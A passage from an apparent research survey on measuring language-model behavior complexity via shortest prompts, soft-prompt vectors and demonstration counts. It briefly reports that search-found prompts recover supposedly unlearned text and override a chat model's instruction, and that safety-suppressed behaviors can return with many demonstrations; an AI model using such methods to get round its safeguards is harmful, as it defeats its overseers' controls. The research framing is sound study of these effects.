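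The main tests used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. As controls, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the random strings already described and sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. The program never found a prompt shorter than the target for either control. With Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion weights, it found one for almost half of the famous quotations. The average ratio for Wikipedia sentences from the training data was between those for the news sentences and the quotations. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations.

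These results might arise because GCG finds useful gradients more easily for some kinds of text than for others. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. The random search did slightly worse, but the groups ranked in the same order.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also applied the method to models that had supposedly forgotten something. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers could still produce a considerable share of them. In another test, an instruction not to give famous quotations stopped a Llama 2 chat model from giving one, but MiniPrompt found a way to produce it with nearly the same number of added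 tokens as without the instruction. A text can therefore become much less likely as a default response while the length of its shortest known prompt hardly changes.

A more recent result casts doubt on the news control. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The procedure compressed a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, as in the 2024 paper, but it also compressed a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorized that statement, so a ratio above one doesn't establish memorization. Cooper and colleagues recommend also running the procedure on comparable text that the model has never seen, and claiming memorization only for results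 that exceed this baseline.

For a measure of complexity, the Brunson result is less of a problem, because a text can be simple for a model by being predictable. It does raise the question of why no news sentence was compressible in 2024. A 20-token sentence might have a code length of about 100 bits, whereas a seven-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 109 raw bits. If the outputs of different prompts are distributed roughly like the model's own samples, some seven-token prompt would probably produce the sentence. This estimate is crude, since greedy outputs differ from samples, but it suggests that the program missed short prompts that existed. Llama 2 may also predict such sentences better than Pythia does.

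### Exhaustive search on a small scale

It is impossible to tell whether a search has missed the shortest prompt without knowing the true minimum length. *Why is prompting hard?* avoids this problem by replacing text with coin tosses, so that a computer can test every prompt up to a set length. In the earlier two-coin example, the predictor initially assigns equal probability to two coins, one with a 20 percent chance of heads and the other with a 70 percent chance. The prompt is a series of tosses that the predictor uses to estimate which coin is in use.

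A head is 3.5 times as likely from the second coin as from the first (0.7 / 0.2), so each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the second coin by 3.5. Each tail multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). A natural prompt for making the predictor behave like the second coin would contain seven heads and three tails, which gives odds of about 339 to 1 and a predicted chance of heads of 69.85 percent. Five heads in a row give odds of about 525 to 1 and a prediction of 69.90 percent, which is slightly closer to 70 percent with half as many tosses. The best prompt within any length limit consists only of heads, although the second coin would rarely produce such a run.

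To someone who didn't know about the two coins, this prompt would look like a request for a coin that always lands heads. It works because the predictor only has to distinguish between two coins, and a head is the strongest evidence for the second. For a predictor trained on coins with every possible bias in equal proportion, the best prompt has about 70 percent heads, provided that the prompt and the sequence to predict are long enough. The best prompt therefore depends on the training data as well as the task. Researchers rarely know a language model's training distribution in such detail, which may be one reason the prompts that search programs find look so odd.

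The 60 percent coin, which the predictor never saw in training, shows why the length of the best prompt can jump. A prediction of 60 percent for the next toss requires odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the 70 percent coin. Two heads and a tail give odds of 4.6 to 1 and a prediction of 61.1 percent, and no other prompt of up to nine tosses comes closer. When the length limit reaches ten tosses, the best prompt becomes five heads and five tails, which give 59.8 percent. It remains the best until the limit reaches 35 tosses, when a prompt of that full length does slightly better. If the task is to predict a long sequence instead of one toss, the best prompt eventually becomes all heads, because the tosses in the sequence themselves shift the predictor's odds heavily toward the 70 percent coin.

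In these experiments, the best prompt never became shorter as the length limit rose. Apart from ties, the same must be true of any model under exhaustive search, because a higher limit only adds longer candidates. If a search returns a worse prompt with a limit of 20 tokens than with a limit of five, it has missed a better prompt that was within its limit.

When a search is limited to one exact length, the best prompt of a longer length can be worse than the best shorter one. Suppose a prediction within five percentage points of 60 percent counts as success. A prompt of one head succeeds, with a prediction of 58.9 percent, and so do some prompts of three and five tosses, but no prompt of two or four tosses does. A program that shortens a working five-toss prompt one toss at a time would fail at four and might never try three or one. Text prompts probably have this problem less often, since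 adding a harmless token usually changes little, but a failure at one length still doesn't rule out success at a shorter one.

Several studies of language models have reported that short prompts do best. *Why is prompting hard?* suggests that weak search at longer lengths may explain some of these results. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary, so a fixed number of tests covers a rapidly shrinking share of them. The coin example shows another way to be misled, because someone who raised the limit from 10 to 30 tosses would see no improvement and might conclude that longer prompts don't help.

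In the researchers' own test with language models, the best prompts were also short, averaging around three words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and a small Gemma 3 model on film reviews, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write candidate prompts of one to about 20 words, and measured how well each prompt prepared the models for positive or negative reviews. They tested only these candidates, so the result doesn't rule out a better long prompt. They note that a long prompt may mention details, such as animation, that don't fit most of the reviews. GPT-2's best prompts for both positive and negative reviews included "Already forgetting about it."

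Too little test data can also mislead a search. If ten tosses of the 70 percent coin happen to include only six heads, the best short prompt for that sample is two heads and a tail, although all heads would be best in the long run. With the film reviews, a search needed about 1,700 reviews to have an even chance of identifying the best prompt on the list, whereas prompt optimization studies typically use about 200. A short prompt found on a small sample may therefore meet the threshold only on that sample.

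### When no prompt is long enough

A search may also fail because no suitable text prompt exists. Yu and colleagues study this possibility for prompts of polynomial length, which have at most c × n^d tokens, where n is the length of the longest answer in the task and c and d are constants. This limit grows more slowly than n if d is below 1, in proportion to n if d is 1, and faster than n if d is above 1.

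They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length, whatever its weights. The proof uses two questions and considers longer and longer answers. The counting argument rules out short prompts for most long answers, and a long enough prompt makes the model answer both questions in almost the same way.

The loss can be large. Yu and colleagues consider N questions that have the same length and last token but different answers, each longer than its question. They show that with a long enough prompt, the average code length of the correct answers can't fall much below log2 N bits. For eight questions that is 3 bits, which the model would achieve by ignoring the question and guessing among the eight answers.

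The result changes if the answers have a maximum length. For a suitable set of questions, Yu and colleagues can then construct a transformer that, for any desired answers, has a prompt of polynomial length that produces them. This length is enough to write out every answer, so the prompt may work as a lookup table. They also construct transformers for which a prompt proportional in length to the answer strongly affects the output without overwhelming the effect of the question, and they advise users to keep prompt length proportional to answer length.

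These theorems don't give a numerical limit for a model in use. The positive results concern specially built transformers, and the negative ones involve constants that could be very large for a trained model. The theorems do mean that a search that fails at 10 tokens may also fail at 10,000. A failed search doesn't show whether no prompt works or a working prompt is just hard to find.

### Readable and unreadable prompts

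Programs such as GCG usually return strings that no person would write, and Cosma's definition excludes such strings. Allowing them may make the shortest prompt considerably shorter, because only a very small fraction of possible prompts are readable. English takes about 3 bits per token to encode, so there are roughly a billion typical ten-token passages of English, compared with about 10^51 ten-token strings in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

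In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) tested how much less effective prompts become when they must be readable. They further trained a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model on short-answer questions, then searched for prompts that would make it produce the answers to 371 test questions. When the prompts didn't have to be readable, GCG found ten-token prompts that often made the answer far more likely than the original question did, but almost all of them were gibberish.

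For readable prompts, the researchers added a second term to the score:

−log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt)

The second term is the prompt's own code length, so a gibberish prompt can match a readable one only if it shortens the answer's code by many bits.

Whether a search returns readable prompts depends on the search method as well as the score. When GCG used the new score from a random start, the prompts remained much less fluent than real questions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore used a different search, which starts from a plausible question written by a second model trained to generate questions from answers. The search then replaces, inserts or deletes tokens at random, and accepts each change with a probability that depends on the score. The resulting prompts were nearly as fluent as real questions and made the answer only slightly less likely than the real questions did.

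The experiment compared effectiveness instead of length, because the GCG prompts all had ten tokens. A second study did measure length, but for a different task. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote text in a compact form that instruction-tuned models can understand but people find hard to read. The rewritten text preserved 99.5 percent of the meaning at 27.9 percent of the original length. If prompts could shrink by the same factor, requiring ordinary prose would make them about 3.6 times as long as necessary. However, the original texts were not the shortest readable versions, so part of the reduction may come from removing padding that a careful writer could also have cut.

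## Counting soft-prompt vectors

Counting the soft-prompt vectors needed to reach a threshold score seems a convenient way to measure a behavior's complexity, because gradient descent can adjust the vectors directly. Unlike the tokens of a text prompt, they can change by arbitrarily small amounts. However, a small count doesn't imply a short description, since one vector has room for thousands of times as many bits as one token.

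### How prompt tuning and prefix tuning work

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced prompt tuning, which adds vectors only at the model's input. The user first chooses the number of vectors and their starting values, which may be random numbers or the embeddings of real words. For each training example, the model converts the input into embeddings, and a program places the vectors in front of them. The frozen model reads the whole sequence and gives the correct output some probability. The loss is that output's code length:

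−log P(output | soft prompt, input)

Gradient descent calculates how the loss depends on each number in the soft prompt and changes those numbers slightly to reduce it. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 of these steps, each on 32 examples, and kept the version that scored best on separate examples. A soft prompt of p vectors is a table of p × e numbers, where e is the length of an embedding.

A few months earlier, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed a method that adds vectors at every layer. At each position, every transformer layer computes a key, which affects how much weight later positions give that position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Prefix tuning uses gradient descent to set the keys and values at the added positions directly, whereas in prompt tuning the model computes them from the soft prompt.

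Prefix tuning gives more control than a soft prompt but takes many more numbers. The medium version of GPT-2 has 24 layers, and each position of a prefix has a key and a value at every layer. The key and the value contain 1,024 numbers each, so one position contains 49,152. One soft-prompt vector for the same model contains 1,024, so a prefix is 48 times as large as a soft prompt of the same length.

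Li and Liang tested how much the extra control matters on the task of turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. They scored the sentences by their overlap with human-written ones. Full prefix tuning scored 69.7, while training only input vectors scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. A soft prompt can copy the embeddings of any text prompt, so input vectors are at least as expressive as text. With a perfect search, the shortest working soft prompt would never have more vectors than the shortest working text prompt has tokens.

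### How the required length varied

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They used five sizes of Google's T5 model, the largest being T5-XXL, with 11 billion weights. Most models needed more than one vector to perform well, but T5-XXL gave strong results with only one. Using more than 20 vectors improved performance only slightly at any model size. Lester and colleagues suggested that a larger model needs less signal to produce a target behavior.

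Counting vectors exaggerates how much the prompt shrinks in larger models, because larger models also have longer vectors. According to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), performance leveled off at 20 vectors for T5-Large and at five for the larger T5-XL, a drop of three quarters. But a vector has 1,024 numbers in T5-Large and 2,048 in T5-XL, so the total fell only by half, from 20,480 numbers to 10,240.

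How well soft prompts worked also depended on pretraining. The original T5 models learned to fill gaps in text, and Lester and colleagues trained them further to continue ordinary text before tuning prompts. Without that step, only two of the five model sizes worked well, and some of the others never produced a valid answer on many of the same tasks.

The best length also varied between tasks. Li and Liang got their best results with a prefix of length 10 for describing tables and 200 for summarizing news articles. In *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021), one or two positions were enough to come within 1 percent of the best score for describing data, whereas summaries kept improving with longer prefixes. Summarization may be the more complex behavior, but Li and Liang also used a different model for each task and had about four times as many examples for summarization.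 Prefixes longer than the best length fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on test data, so the larger dataset may have allowed a longer prefix before overfitting set in.

The best length for a single task can depend on what else is trained. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) tested prefixes of up to 300 positions for converting navigation requests into a formal representation. One position gave decent accuracy. The best length was 10 when the researchers trained only the prefix, and 80 when they also trained the embeddings of some special tokens.

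### Reconstructing a text from one vector

A vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 raw bits, enough for about 3,860 tokens at 17 bits each, but a model may be unable to use most of that space. Researchers can test how much it can use by storing a text in the vector and having the model reproduce it.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues trained one vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps, to make a frozen model predict the text token by token. They took 50 passages of each length from old books and recorded the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly. This length was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 80 tokens for the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes nearly the same training procedure.

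The books may have been in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, so the researchers also tested fan fiction published after October 2024. The model could again reproduce 1,568 tokens from a single vector. It could also reproduce 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which rules out the explanation that the vector only triggers recall of memorized text.

A text's code length predicted whether a model could reproduce it from a soft-prompt vector better than its number of tokens did. Kuratov and colleagues measured each text's code length in bits with and without the vector and called the difference the information gain. This is the same quantity as Pass's value of a prompt, with a vector in place of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The model could reproduce a text if its code length without the vector was below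 the model's limit. For texts above the limit, the vector still removed a roughly constant number of bits. Random words take more bits per token than prose, so a vector can encode fewer of them.

Additional vectors added capacity almost in proportion. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced texts of 7,168 tokens, compared with 512 for one vector.

An accuracy of 99 percent overstates how well the model can generate a text by itself, because the model received the correct earlier tokens at every step. When it has to continue from its own output, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that reached 99.1 percent accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B with the correct earlier tokens supplied. When the model continued from its own output, it got only 0.4 percent of the tokens right, because the errors were concentrated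 in the first two tokens.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, only for as long as the model reproduced all of it. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average. Restricting the training to 256 directions for each text raised this to 1,697, probably because it made the search easier. As with text prompts, a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists.

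Capacity also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Qwen3-8B reproduced only 774 tokens. When Tarasov and colleagues removed all but its first layer and briefly retrained the rest, it reproduced 119 tokens. Capacity generally rose with the number of layers, although a version of SmolLM2 with 8 of its 24 layers had a higher capacity than the full model.

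### From vectors to bits

The information gain gives a rough lower limit on the number of bits in these vectors. Suppose an input carries k bits, so it can take 2^k forms. For any one form v, the ratio P(z | v) / P(z) averages 1 over texts z drawn from the model's own distribution. The largest of the 2^k ratios therefore averages at most 2^k, so the chance of a gain above k + c bits is at most 2^−c. If passages from books resemble the model's own samples closely enough, vectors that save 4,866 bits on a typical passage must carry at least about that many bits. An efficient code for them would then need between about 4,900 bits and the raw 65,536.

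That range is too wide to rank behaviors, and it applies to vectors that store a long text. A vector that stands for a simple instruction may need far fewer bits. One could find out how many by rounding its numbers more and more coarsely until the score falls below the threshold. Patterns in the numbers might also allow a shorter code.

*Decomposed Prompt Tuning via Low-Rank Reparameterization* (2023) takes the second approach. It writes a soft prompt of c vectors, each with e numbers, as the product of an e × b table and a b × c table. With 100 vectors of 1,024 numbers and b = 10, this reduces 102,400 numbers to 11,240. The reduction relies on similarities between vectors, so the method can't shorten a prompt that has only one vector. It also doesn't determine how many bits each number needs.

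Vectors that store texts may need high precision. *CoRoVA* (2025), which describes a code-completion system, reports that small changes to such a vector often made the model reconstruct a completely different text. A soft prompt for a task probably tolerates more rounding, since many different outputs can meet the threshold, but that is a guess.

When soft prompts share trained directions, it is easy to leave those directions out of the count. Tarasov and colleagues trained a single set of 256 directions for 50 texts, so that only 256 numbers differed from one text to the next. That is an eighth of the 2,048 numbers in a normal vector for their model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which still reproduced 742 tokens on average. But the shared directions comprise more than 520,000 numbers, or over 10,000 per text, which is more than the original vectors contained. When the researchers reused the directions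 for 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7 tokens. The directions had evidently absorbed much of the information about the first 50 texts, so the count has to include them.

### Replacing a long instruction with one vector

A vector that makes a model recite a prompt may not make the model follow it. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to train a vector that makes a model follow a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. They call this vector a behavior-equivalent token, although it matches no token in the vocabulary.

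They first trained a helper vector that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it. They then trained a separate vector for each system prompt, with two aims. The first was for the model to reproduce the system prompt when given the vector followed by the helper. The second, which had nine times the weight, was for the model to give each token of the answer to a user's question nearly the same probability with the vector before the question as with the full prompt. The method needs sample questions but no reference answers, and 100 to 180 questions were enough.

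One test used role-playing prompts of about 337 tokens, each describing a character. GPT-4o judged the answers against reference answers. The other test used grade-school mathematics problems, with a prompt of about 1,584 tokens that was mostly worked examples. The table gives the percentage of role-playing comparisons won and of mathematics problems solved.

| Input before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, role-playing | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, role-playing | Qwen3-4B, mathematics |
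|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 73.7 | 38.8 | 70.0 |
| Full system prompt | 69.3 | 82.0 | 94.5 | 82.4 |
| One vector trained only to reproduce the prompt | 21.4 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary soft prompt, 1 vector | 46.7 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary soft prompt, 16 vectors | 28.5 | 73.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 |
| Behavior-equivalent token | 66.2 | 81.7 | 92.9 | 83.2 |

Dong and colleagues report that, across four models, their vector kept an average of 98.9 percent of the full prompt's performance. This measure is generous because the models already did fairly well with no prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing, the full prompt added 8.9 points and the vector added 5.8, or 65 percent as much. With Qwen3-4B, the vector recovered 97 percent of a much larger improvement, which is stronger evidence that it can replace the prompt.

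The vector trained only to reproduce the prompt did worse than no prompt in three of the four columns, all except Qwen3-4B on role-playing. Tarasov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they placed a text-storing vector in front of the text it stored. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62 to 41 percent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage and where guessing would give 25 percent. The vector steers the model toward reciting the text and interferes with other uses of the text. The information gain therefore measures how much text a vector can store, and is a poor guide to how complex an instruction the vector can convey.

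The ordinary soft prompts show that the training method can matter more than the number of vectors. On role-playing, 16 vectors did worse than one, although training could in principle have made most of the extra vectors nearly harmless. A different training method found a single vector that nearly conveyed the role, but someone who judged complexity by the ordinary soft prompts alone would have concluded that one vector can't convey it.

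These vectors take more bits to store than the prompts they replace. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a role-playing prompt of 337 tokens has about 5,700 raw bits, while the vector that replaces it in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536. Even a prompt of 3,000 tokens, the length in the researchers' headline result, has only about 51,000. The vector does save computation, because the model has fewer positions to process.

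Counting vectors also fails to separate simple behaviors from complex ones. If one vector can convey a plain request, a detailed character or a set of worked examples, all three count as equally complex. Only the number of bits needed within that vector could distinguish them.

### What a prefix cannot change

Although one vector can carry a lot of information, the frozen weights limit what it can do. Like a text prompt, a prefix adds new values to the weighted average that an attention layer outputs. If the prefix takes a share w of the weight, the new output is

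(1 − w) × (output without the prefix) + (weighted sum of the prefix's values)

Suppose three tokens of a question have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the total weight, these fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first token still has twice the weight of the second. No prefix can make the layer favor the second token, even if a task requires it, as long as the layer's other inputs stay the same.

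Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is a severe limitation, since a prefix can only bias a layer's output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much it matters. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but performance was still poor. The two positions are compatible. A prefix can't change how the original tokens rank by attention weight within a single layer, but it changes that layer's output, and therefore the next layer's inputs, so the ranking may change there. It can also draw attention away from all the original tokens at once.

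*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that there can be behaviors that no soft prompt produces in a one-layer transformer, however many vectors the prompt has. The proof constructs two examples that end in the same token but require different outputs there. Given some assumptions about the weights, no soft prompt makes the model produce both outputs, though changing the weights could.

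Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. For any required accuracy, one can construct a single transformer that approximates every function in a broad class, given a different soft prompt for each function. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a version of this result that needs only one attention head per layer. These theorems assume weights designed for the purpose, and they show only that a suitable prompt exists. Finding that prompt by training may be very hard.

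The prompts may also have to be extremely long. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) cites an earlier result in which the length needed for an error of ε grows like ε^−O(p²), where p is the number of input dimensions. Its own construction, for functions of smoothness β (roughly, how many times they can be differentiated), needs a length that grows like ε^(−p/(2β)). With ten input dimensions and an error of 0.1, this is 100,000 positions for β = 1 and ten for β = 5, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The prompt contains a description of the function, and less smooth functions take longer to describe.

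### When only a change of weights works

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the limits of trained models, using coin tosses so that they could calculate the best possible predictions. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 tosses. Each sequence came from a coin whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then looked for prefixes of six tokens or six vectors that would prepare the network for a new source of tosses.

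When the source was one coin with a 20 percent chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions, but none of the possible text prompts of six tosses did. Theory predicts this result for the text prompts, because an ideal predictor trained on such coins gives heads a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. After one head and five tails, it gives heads a probability of 25 percent and is still unsure enough of the coin's bias that later tosses would change its prediction. A long enough text prompt would make it nearly certain of the bias. The six vectors apparently put the network into a state that no six tosses could produce.

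The second source generated each sequence with one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. One coin had a 20 percent chance of heads and the other an 80 percent chance. No prefix of six tokens or vectors gave optimal predictions, and a control with 25 vectors failed too. Changing all the weights worked. In the transformer, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, also worked.

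After any sequence of tosses, the ideal predictor finds a single range of values most plausible for the coin's bias, but the mixture requires it to believe in two separate values and nothing between them. Pretraining covered both coins, so the difficulty was in combining them. Genewein and colleagues find that prompting an ideal predictor also fails when a task requires behavior substantially different from anything in pretraining. They note that it is hard to say which tasks are that new for a large language model, because its training data are so varied.

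This theory covers text prompts fed to an ideal predictor, not soft prompts. But soft prompts improved predictions for the mixture without making them optimal, so the limit seems to apply to them too, at least in these small networks. If complexity is measured by the number of vectors needed, some behaviors therefore have no finite value at a strict threshold, even though a small change to the weights produces them. At a looser threshold, the same behavior may need only a few vectors.

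### Whether a soft prompt names a concept

A vector that makes a model perform a task does not necessarily name a concept the model already has. One possible check is to look at the tokens nearest to the vector. Lester and colleagues compared the vectors in their soft prompts with the embeddings of real tokens and found that the tokens closest to a vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, were often close to words like "science" and "technology". But the prompts made little sense when read as sequences. Vectors that began as the embeddings of answer labels also tended to stay close to them, so some of the neighbors were left over from the start of training.

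*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that, for a given task and any text, one can find a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell out that text but which performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. For example, the tokens nearest to a prompt that makes a model classify film reviews might spell out a request to write a poem. The paper notes that training from different random starts gives different prompts for the same task, and that their nearest tokens often seem irrelevant to it.

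This is plausible because choosing the nearest token keeps at most 17 bits of a vector that may have 65,536, and many very different vectors share the same nearest token. Kuratov and colleagues similarly found that vectors trained from different starting points to reproduce the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the line between two vectors for the same text reproduced the text with errors.

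An unreadable vector could still invoke a concept that the model has but no short phrase expresses. Performance on new inputs is better evidence of this than the tokens nearest the vector. A vector of 65,536 bits can store the answers to 65,536 yes-or-no questions, so success on the training examples proves little. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested them on questions from other sources, which a stored list of training answers could not answer. On textbook questions, the soft prompts scored 66.8, compared with 54.3 for a model whose weights they had trained on the same data.

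Generalization doesn't show that the concept came from pretraining, because a soft prompt can also supply a rule that the model lacks. Genewein and colleagues trained six-vector prompts for transformers with random weights and got nearly optimal predictions of coin tosses, at least for sequences no longer than those used in training. The same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, for any function in a certain smooth class, a random transformer almost surely has a soft prompt that makes it approximate the function, and that longer prompts allow better approximations.

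A transformer with random weights has no learned concepts for a prompt to refer to, so the information about the function must come from the prompt. Part of a soft prompt for a trained model could also supply information that the model lacks. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would help to show how much of the information comes from pretraining. If the trained model needs far fewer bits than the copy, its weights supply the difference, whereas a behavior that takes about as many bits in both gains little from pretraining.

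## Counting in-context demonstrations

Some behaviors are easier to show than to describe, so a user may put worked examples in the prompt instead of an instruction. The number of examples the model needs then gives another measure of complexity. For a threshold score τ, the demonstration count is

N(τ) = min { n : E[ score with n demonstrations ] ≥ τ }

The expectation E averages over random choices of demonstrations, their order and the test inputs, so estimating it takes many runs. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, shuffled each dataset ten times, gave the model the first n examples of each shuffle, and averaged its accuracy on 250 test questions. With 250 questions and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Where accuracy rises slowly with more demonstrations, an error of that size can change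 the count by hundreds.

Random examples give a higher count than examples picked to suit each question. On Banking-77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels, Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with those that shared the most words with the question. Matching examples gave higher accuracy than random ones, by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports that several selection methods had no significant advantage over random choice at 64 examples. A count based on matching examples is also hard to interpret, because each question gets a different prompt and the count leaves out the large collection that the examples came from.

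The order of the examples also matters. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by label still lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

The same number of demonstrations can contain very different amounts of text. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) lists datasets whose average demonstration length ranges from 9 tokens, for short requests with a label, to 621 tokens, for news articles with a summary. A hundred demonstrations therefore take about 900 tokens in the first case and 62,000 in the second.

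### Power laws and their floors

Performance often improves quickly over the first few examples and then more slowly. A power law describes this pattern:

loss(n) = C n^(−a) + L

The loss is the average code length of the correct answer, C is the part of the loss that examples can remove, measured at n = 1, and a sets how fast it shrinks. L is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. Setting the loss equal to a threshold τ and solving for n gives

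N(τ) = ( C / (τ − L) )^(1/a)

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose C is 2 bits, a is 0.5 and L is 0.3 bits. A threshold of 0.5 bits, which corresponds to giving each correct answer a probability of 71 percent, takes (2 / 0.2)² = 100 examples. A threshold of 0.4 bits, or 76 percent, takes 400, and 0.35 bits takes 1,600. A threshold of 0.25 bits lies below the floor, so no number of examples is enough. Even a million would leave the loss at 0.302 bits.

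The choice of threshold can also change which of two behaviors counts as more complex. Another behavior with the same a, but with C = 1 and L = 0.4, needs 3 examples at a threshold of 1 bit, while the original behavior needs 9. At 0.45 bits, the new behavior needs 400 examples and the original needs 178. At 0.4 bits, no finite number of examples is enough for the new behavior.

When the threshold is close to the floor, L, a small error in L can change the count a lot. If the floor in the original example were 0.35 bits instead of 0.3, a threshold of 0.4 would take 1,600 examples instead of 400. Researchers have to estimate L from a limited range of n, so extrapolating from a few short prompts is risky. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested such extrapolation on small models trained on artificial sequences. When they fitted the power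 law to the whole curve, its typical error was 2.7 percent of the average probability. When they fitted it to the first 5 percent of the points and predicted the rest, the error was 6.2 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for a formula based on Bayes' theorem. Their results also indicate that behaviors suppressed by safety training can return along similar curves as demonstrations are added.

### When more examples stop helping

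Performance can get worse as a prompt grows, so a power law in which error always falls does not always fit. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds and sometimes thousands of demonstrations. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agarwal's team found strong gains across tasks, including translation for languages with little written data, but that performance on some tasks rose and fell as they added demonstrations.

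Classification benefits most reliably from more demonstrations. When Bertsch and colleagues increased the number from 10 to 1,000 for a version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens, accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. This may be partly because ten examples can show at most ten labels, and one of the datasets has 151. On that dataset, the accuracy of the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B leveled off fairly early, though further examples still reduced the number of invalid labels they produced.

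Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. As prompts grew, classification improved steadily, summarization improved at a slowing rate, and translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. In classification, removing the 10 percent of examples most similar to the question hurt performance more than removing the 10 percent least similar. In mathematics and summarization, it made little difference which group was removed. Long classification prompts therefore seem to work partly as a reference table, with the model finding a similar case and copying its label. If so, a high demonstration count may reflect the number of cases the prompt must cover more than the complexity of the rule.

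Long prompts barely improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on many reasoning tasks. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, compared short and long prompts on four collections of reasoning problems and found only eight tasks where many examples beat a few by more than one point. On those eight, accuracy averaged 87.1 percent with 8 examples and 91.0 percent with 100 or 150, which took 42,461 tokens. They then had GPT-4.1 write a short summary of what the examples taught. The summary and two examples together took 2,036 tokens and gave 90.0 percent. A prompt about a twentieth as long therefore gave most of the benefit, so a large demonstration count doesn't imply that a behavior needs a long description.

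Salim and colleagues used prompts of up to a million tokens to help two models with 7 and 8 billion weights translate to and from Javanese and Sundanese. Translation quality usually peaked at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and dropped markedly in the second half of the context window, sometimes below the quality with no examples. Instructions and responses written only in Javanese or Sundanese helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of translated sentence pairs. Much of the benefit of the translated pairs may therefore have come from making the models more familiar with the language, rather than from showing them how to translate.

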